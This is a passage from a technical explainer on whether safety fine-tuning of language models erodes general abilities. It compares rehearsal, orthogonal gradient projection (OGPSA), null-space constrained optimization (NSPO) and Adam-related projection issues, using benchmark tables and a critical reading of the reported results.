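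A team can easily fail to protect an ability it didn't think to rehearse. Jin and Ren's forecast-guided rehearsal, for example, did almost nothing for instruction following. A forecast based on overlap would not automatically solve this problem, because measuring the overlap with an ability requires examples of it, and a team that has those examples could rehearse them. The forecast would be most useful when a team has examples of hundreds of abilities, can't rehearse them all equally, and needs to decide which to rehearse more.

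### Is overlap the reason rehearsal works?

The gradient from rehearsing old material opposes a rise in the old loss whether the cause is shared representations, an unfamiliar writing style or random drift in the weights. InstructGPT's recovery therefore shows that a model can keep more of its old abilities while learning the new behaviour, but not that representational overlap caused the original degradation.

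The cat experiment is better evidence because both versions used the same number of old images, and overlap measured beforehand showed which classes needed more of them. But the network was also most likely to mislabel the similar classes as cats, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of shared representations from that of competition between answers. Saxena and colleagues also didn't try giving the most rehearsal to the least similar classes.

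A comparable test for safety training would fine-tune copies of one model on the same refusals, each with the same amount of rehearsal. One copy would rehearse the abilities that overlap most with refusing, another those that overlap least, and a third a random selection. Researchers would then test every ability in every copy, because rehearsing an ability usually helps it regardless of overlap. If overlap predicts which abilities need protection, the first copy should have the smallest total loss. To show that overlap is worth measuring, the first copy would also have to lose less than a fourth copy that rehearses the abilities earlier safety training runs damaged most.

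## Does removing the overlapping part of the update prevent the loss?

In experiments so far, removing the part of each safety update that overlaps with general abilities, a method called projection, has mostly prevented the loss, and language models usually stayed nearly as safe. Projection gives better evidence for the overlap explanation than rehearsal does because it targets the overlap directly. But it also protected abilities that the reference data didn't cover, and it did almost nothing to protect factual recall when it used gradients measured only before training.

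### How the projection works

Sun and colleagues call their method OGPSA, short for orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment. It has five steps:

1. Collect two small reference sets. One has 200 examples of helpful answers from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, and the other has 200 truthful answers from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with invented ones.
2. Calculate the gradient of the model's loss on a batch from each set.
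3. Scale the first gradient to length 1 and call it u₁. Subtract from the second gradient its part along u₁, and scale what remains to get u₂. If almost nothing remains, drop the second direction.
4. At every training step, subtract from the safety gradient g its parts along both directions.
5. Measure the reference gradients again every 30 steps in SFT, or every 5 in DPO.

The fourth step is:

projected gradient = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

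The projected update has no gradient overlap with either reference set, so to first order it leaves both reference losses unchanged. Because projection removes overlap of either sign, it also blocks any improvement safety training would have made. It removes only two directions from a space with more than seven billion dimensions, so it can prevent a capability loss only if much of the damage comes from changes along those two.

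### Effect on the losses

These are the scores for Qwen 2.5 7B after supervised safety training. Rehearsal adds 10,000 UltraFeedback examples to the 10,000 safety examples. Averaging takes the mean of the original and safety-trained weights.

| Benchmark | Before | No protection | Projection | Rehearsal | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.83 | 90.48 | 87.37 | 70.38 | 66.65 |
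| WildChat | 16.00 | 64.20 | 57.60 | 26.60 | 45.60 |
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.61 | 3.47 | 2.24 |
| IFEval | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.03 | 53.42 | 61.74 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.21 | 69.93 | 72.64 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 34.18 | 34.68 | 23.57 | 34.04 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 69.48 | 69.72 | 75.35 | 73.82 |

Projection prevented all of the loss on short facts and 82% of the loss on instruction following, while keeping 93% of the safety gain on StrongReject. A refusal counts as a success on every safety test, and the researchers used only the harmful prompts from XSTest, so the results don't show whether the protected model refuses fewer harmless requests.

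Projection shortens the gradient, so the model may have lost less simply because it trained less. Averaging helps test this because it undoes part of the safety training in every direction. It prevented 63% of the loss on instruction following but kept only 48% of the StrongReject gain. The contrast was similar in Llama's DPO run, where instruction following had fallen by 26 points. Projection and averaging each prevented about 85% of that loss, but projection kept 71% of the StrongReject gain, compared with 40% for averaging. So the direction of the update matters as well as its size.

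Rehearsal restored the SimpleQA score but lost almost half of the StrongReject gain, and the GPQA score fell to about the level of guessing. This was probably an unfair test of rehearsal, because the general examples were much longer than the safety ones and made up 84% of the text. They also came from an outside dataset instead of the model's own answers, which may explain why instruction following fell further than in unprotected training. Rehearsal took 4 hours 5 minutes, compared with 2 hours 56 minutes for projection and 1 hour 49 minutes for unprotected training.

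Projection also worked poorly in some cases. It barely changed the loss on misleading text (AdvGLUE), while rehearsal prevented most of that loss. When Qwen went through SFT and then DPO, its final MMLU score was lower with projection (70.64) than without it (72.14). In Llama's supervised run, projection prevented only 31% of the loss on instruction following.

Removing the overlap also doesn't easily explain two improvements. Llama's SimpleQA score rose from 1.90 before safety training to about 3 with projection, but to first order, projection only keeps the reference losses constant. In Qwen's DPO run, projection raised the StrongReject score from 63.60 to 72.64, although removing part of the safety gradient should, if anything, slow safety learning. Projection probably also changes training in some other way.

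Sun and colleagues report an "average gain" on Qwen of 33.91% for unprotected SFT and 39.06% with projection. Their scores show that this is the mean percentage change across all ten benchmarks, so tests with low starting scores dominate it. WildChat alone supplies two thirds of the 39.06%. Projection's entire advantage comes from SimpleQA, where the two methods' scores differ by less than three points. Without SimpleQA, the average gain would be 46.2% for unprotected SFT and 42.5% with projection. The researchers advise reading the individual scores alongside the average.

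### Does projection protect the matching abilities?

If overlap with a particular ability causes its loss, removing that ability's gradient should protect it more than removing some other gradient. Sun and colleagues tested this on Qwen by changing the reference data:

| Reference data | SimpleQA, SFT | IFEval, SFT | HHH, SFT | SimpleQA, DPO | IFEval, DPO | HHH, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
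| No projection | 0.79 | 57.30 | 88.34 | 1.57 | 63.22 | 87.52 |
| Helpful answers | 1.16 | 58.04 | 87.50 | 1.94 | 62.48 | 88.74 |
| Truthful answers | 3.70 | 62.85 | 87.92 | 3.17 | 61.74 | 87.54 |
| Both | 3.61 | 63.03 | 87.07 | 3.35 | 63.40 | 90.68 |
| School mathematics | 3.44 | 60.63 | 90.38 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The DPO results partly fit the prediction. Removing the truthful direction from the update restored the SimpleQA score and left HHH unchanged, while removing the helpful direction raised HHH by 1.2 points and did little for SimpleQA. But that gain is small enough to be noise, and in SFT, removing the helpful direction slightly lowered HHH. Also in SFT, removing the truthful direction protected instruction following much better than removing the helpful one did. The HHH scores are unreliable too. With both directions removed in SFT, the score is 89.97 in the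 main results but 87.07 in the ablation, so whether projection raised or lowered it depends on which figure is right.

The mathematics row is harder to explain as a specific effect. Projecting away from the gradients of 200 school mathematics problems prevented the whole loss on short facts, and the StrongReject score was slightly higher than without projection. Knowing a date and solving a word problem seem to have little in common. Perhaps both reference sets protect something more general, such as the habit of committing to a definite answer. If safety training had made Qwen decline factual questions, protecting that habit would restore the SimpleQA score whatever the subject of the reference data. Counting refusals on SimpleQA would test this, but the paper doesn't report that count.

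A forecaster who found a large overlap between refusals and the truthful gradient would therefore have correctly flagged SimpleQA as at risk, but a large overlap with mathematics might have led to the same forecast. There is stronger evidence that projection can prevent a loss than that it can be used to distinguish one capability's loss from another's.

### Gradients measured before training

A forecast can use only what is known at the start, so the most relevant test is what happens when the reference gradients are never refreshed. These are the results for Qwen's DPO run, which lasted about 78 steps:

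| Reference gradients measured | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 steps | 3.49 | 59.89 | 80.59 |
| Every 5 steps | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.64 |
| Every 10 steps | 2.91 | 61.92 | 65.04 |
| Once, at the start | 1.50 | 60.81 | 65.07 |
| No projection | 1.57 | 63.22 | 63.60 |

Projection with gradients measured only once did not protect SimpleQA. SFT showed the same pattern. The score was 0.79 without projection, 1.02 with gradients that were never refreshed, and 3.61 with gradients refreshed every 30 steps. Sun and colleagues conclude that the gradient directions become outdated as the weights change.

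The first measurement may also have contained little information. In the linear layer from earlier, the old gradient starts at zero, so there is nothing to project away. After one step at a learning rate of 0.25, the old output is 0.25 too high. If we measure the old gradient again now, it points along the old input, (1, 1, 0), and projecting later steps away from it keeps the error at 0.25 instead of letting it grow to 0.5.

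A language model's gradients on a well-learned ability aren't exactly zero, but they may be small and noisy until training starts to damage that ability. If so, refreshed gradients may work partly because they reflect damage already under way. They can therefore help protect a model during training, but not forecast the damage beforehand. Refreshing also draws new reference examples, which could account for some of the benefit, although using 50 examples per set instead of 200 made little difference to SimpleQA results.

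### Projecting away from activations

Niu and colleagues use activations instead of gradients in their null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They run 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the original model, and record the activations K that enter each weight matrix. They then allow only weight changes that satisfy:

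weight change × K = 0

If a change to a weight matrix is confined to directions that the recorded activations don't use, the matrix's output stays the same for all of those activations. These directions form the null space. In practice few directions are completely unused, so the researchers also allow those in which the recorded activations are very weak.

In the linear example, this method would project away from the old input, which isn't zero, so it would protect the old output from the first step onward. The weights would change by (⅓, −⅓, ⅔), the same change that interleaved training approaches.

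The researchers calculate the null space once and never refresh it. In principle it stays valid, because if no layer changes its output on the recorded examples, the next layer keeps receiving the same activations. Measurements may therefore go out of date only when they are based on gradients. But the condition K imposes has no sign, so it can identify which changes would be safe but not which abilities an ordinary update would help or harm.

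The safety training was reinforcement learning on about 11,000 prompts, with a separate safety classifier scoring the answers. The rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 7.5% to 0.2% in Llama 3 8B and from 13.8% to 0.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B. General abilities changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
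| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 23.18 | 22.47 | 27.72 | 27.68 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

Qwen lost essentially nothing. Llama lost 2.9 points on instruction following, slightly more than the maximum of 2.67% that the paper gives in its text, and smaller amounts on graduate-level knowledge and olympiad problems. (Young places the method's exceptions in mathematics and coding, but the largest loss was in neither.)

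The best evidence that projection protected the model's general abilities is a comparison with a run trained the same way without it. That model became safe but lost a lot of general ability. Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the original model protected its abilities but made it much less safe, whereas projection largely achieved both safety and protection. With projection, the weights appeared to move further than in either of the other runs, while the representations of general prompts moved less than in the run with neither projection nor the penalty. This fits the earlier finding that the size of a weight change poorly predicts how much ability a model loses.

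Here too, the protection wasn't specific to the kind of text used. Qwen scored 83.2 on GSM8K when the researchers built its null space from code alone, and 82.9 when they used mathematics alone. Its coding scores were 24.4 and 24.5, respectively. Activations on different kinds of text may share most of their main directions, in which case protecting one ability protects many others. But Qwen lost so little with NSPO that this comparison could hardly have revealed a difference.

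### Does the optimizer put the overlap back?

Projection removes the overlap from the gradient, but the optimizer can reintroduce it before the weights change. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 1, 1) and the projected gradient is (2, −1, −1), which is at right angles to it. Adam's first step would be proportional to (1, −1, −1), which overlaps with the protected direction again.

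*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection (2023)* reported that networks trained on three games in a row forgot earlier games when projected gradients passed through Adam. Its method therefore projects Adam's output instead.

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, measured how much overlap returns. They protected the strongest 99% of the directions in each weight matrix of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, then trained it for 60 steps on eight examples:

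| What they projected | Rise in loss on unrelated text | Share of weight change in protected directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 98% |
| The gradient | 0.72 | 69% |
| The gradient and Adam's step | 3.28 | 0% |
| Adam's step only | 0.13 | 0% |

Projecting the gradient prevented almost all of the damage, even though most of the weight change still lay in the protected directions. Projecting both the gradient and the step removed the overlap completely but did more damage than projecting the gradient alone. The amount of overlap left in the weight change therefore doesn't explain how much the model forgot. The protected directions come from the weights and not from any particular ability, so the measure may be too broad to pick out the overlap that matters.

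In larger models, Chavan and colleagues projected only Adam's step. Ordinary fine-tuning on science lowered the general ability of Qwen3 models by 30 to 40 points, but with projection the models with at least 8 billion parameters stayed within about 1% of their original performance. Refreshing the protected directions weakened the protection because each refresh protects the current model instead of the original. Refreshing had the opposite effect in OGPSA.

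Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, found another problem that affects methods that shrink the gradient along protected directions without removing it. If a method halves the gradient in some direction, Adam's divisor also roughly halves there, so the step stays about the same size. They trained a 256-million-parameter language model on eight subjects in turn. When the subjects overlapped heavily, forgetting was 13.2 without protection and 12.5 to 12.8 with standard projection methods. In an easier test with less overlap, projection reduced it from 12.6 to between 10.3 and 10.8.

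Projection therefore helped least where the overlap was greatest. This is still consistent with the overlap explanation, because Hu and colleagues reduced forgetting in the harder test to 9.4 by keeping Adam's divisor at its original size and adjusting the projection's strength to the overlap. The update rules for OGPSA and NSPO are written for plain gradient descent. If their experiments used Adam, as is usual for language models, some of the removed overlap probably came back.

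### Has anyone repeated the results?

As far as we know, no independent group has repeated either safety experiment. The closest is *SAVeR²*, which projects the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the gradient for reasoning:

projected gradient = g − min(0, g · r) × r / (r · r)

Here g is the safety gradient and r is the reasoning gradient. If the two point in similar directions, the formula changes nothing, so safety training can still help reasoning. The researchers tested the formula on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, mixing reasoning problems into the safety training both with and without projection. The model scored 92.8 on MATH-500 before training, 90.6 after training without projection and 93.1 after training with it. On 500 questions, a difference of 2.5 points could be due to chance.

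The paper describes the method as effectively eliminating the safety tax, but the coding score fell from 39.8 to 33.7 even with projection, compared with 32.5 without it. Training included coding problems, so the method had coding gradients it could use to protect that skill. One reason for the remaining loss may be that the method keeps the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, to preserve more of the safety gradient. If the overlap explanation is right, the examples it leaves out are the ones that most need protection.
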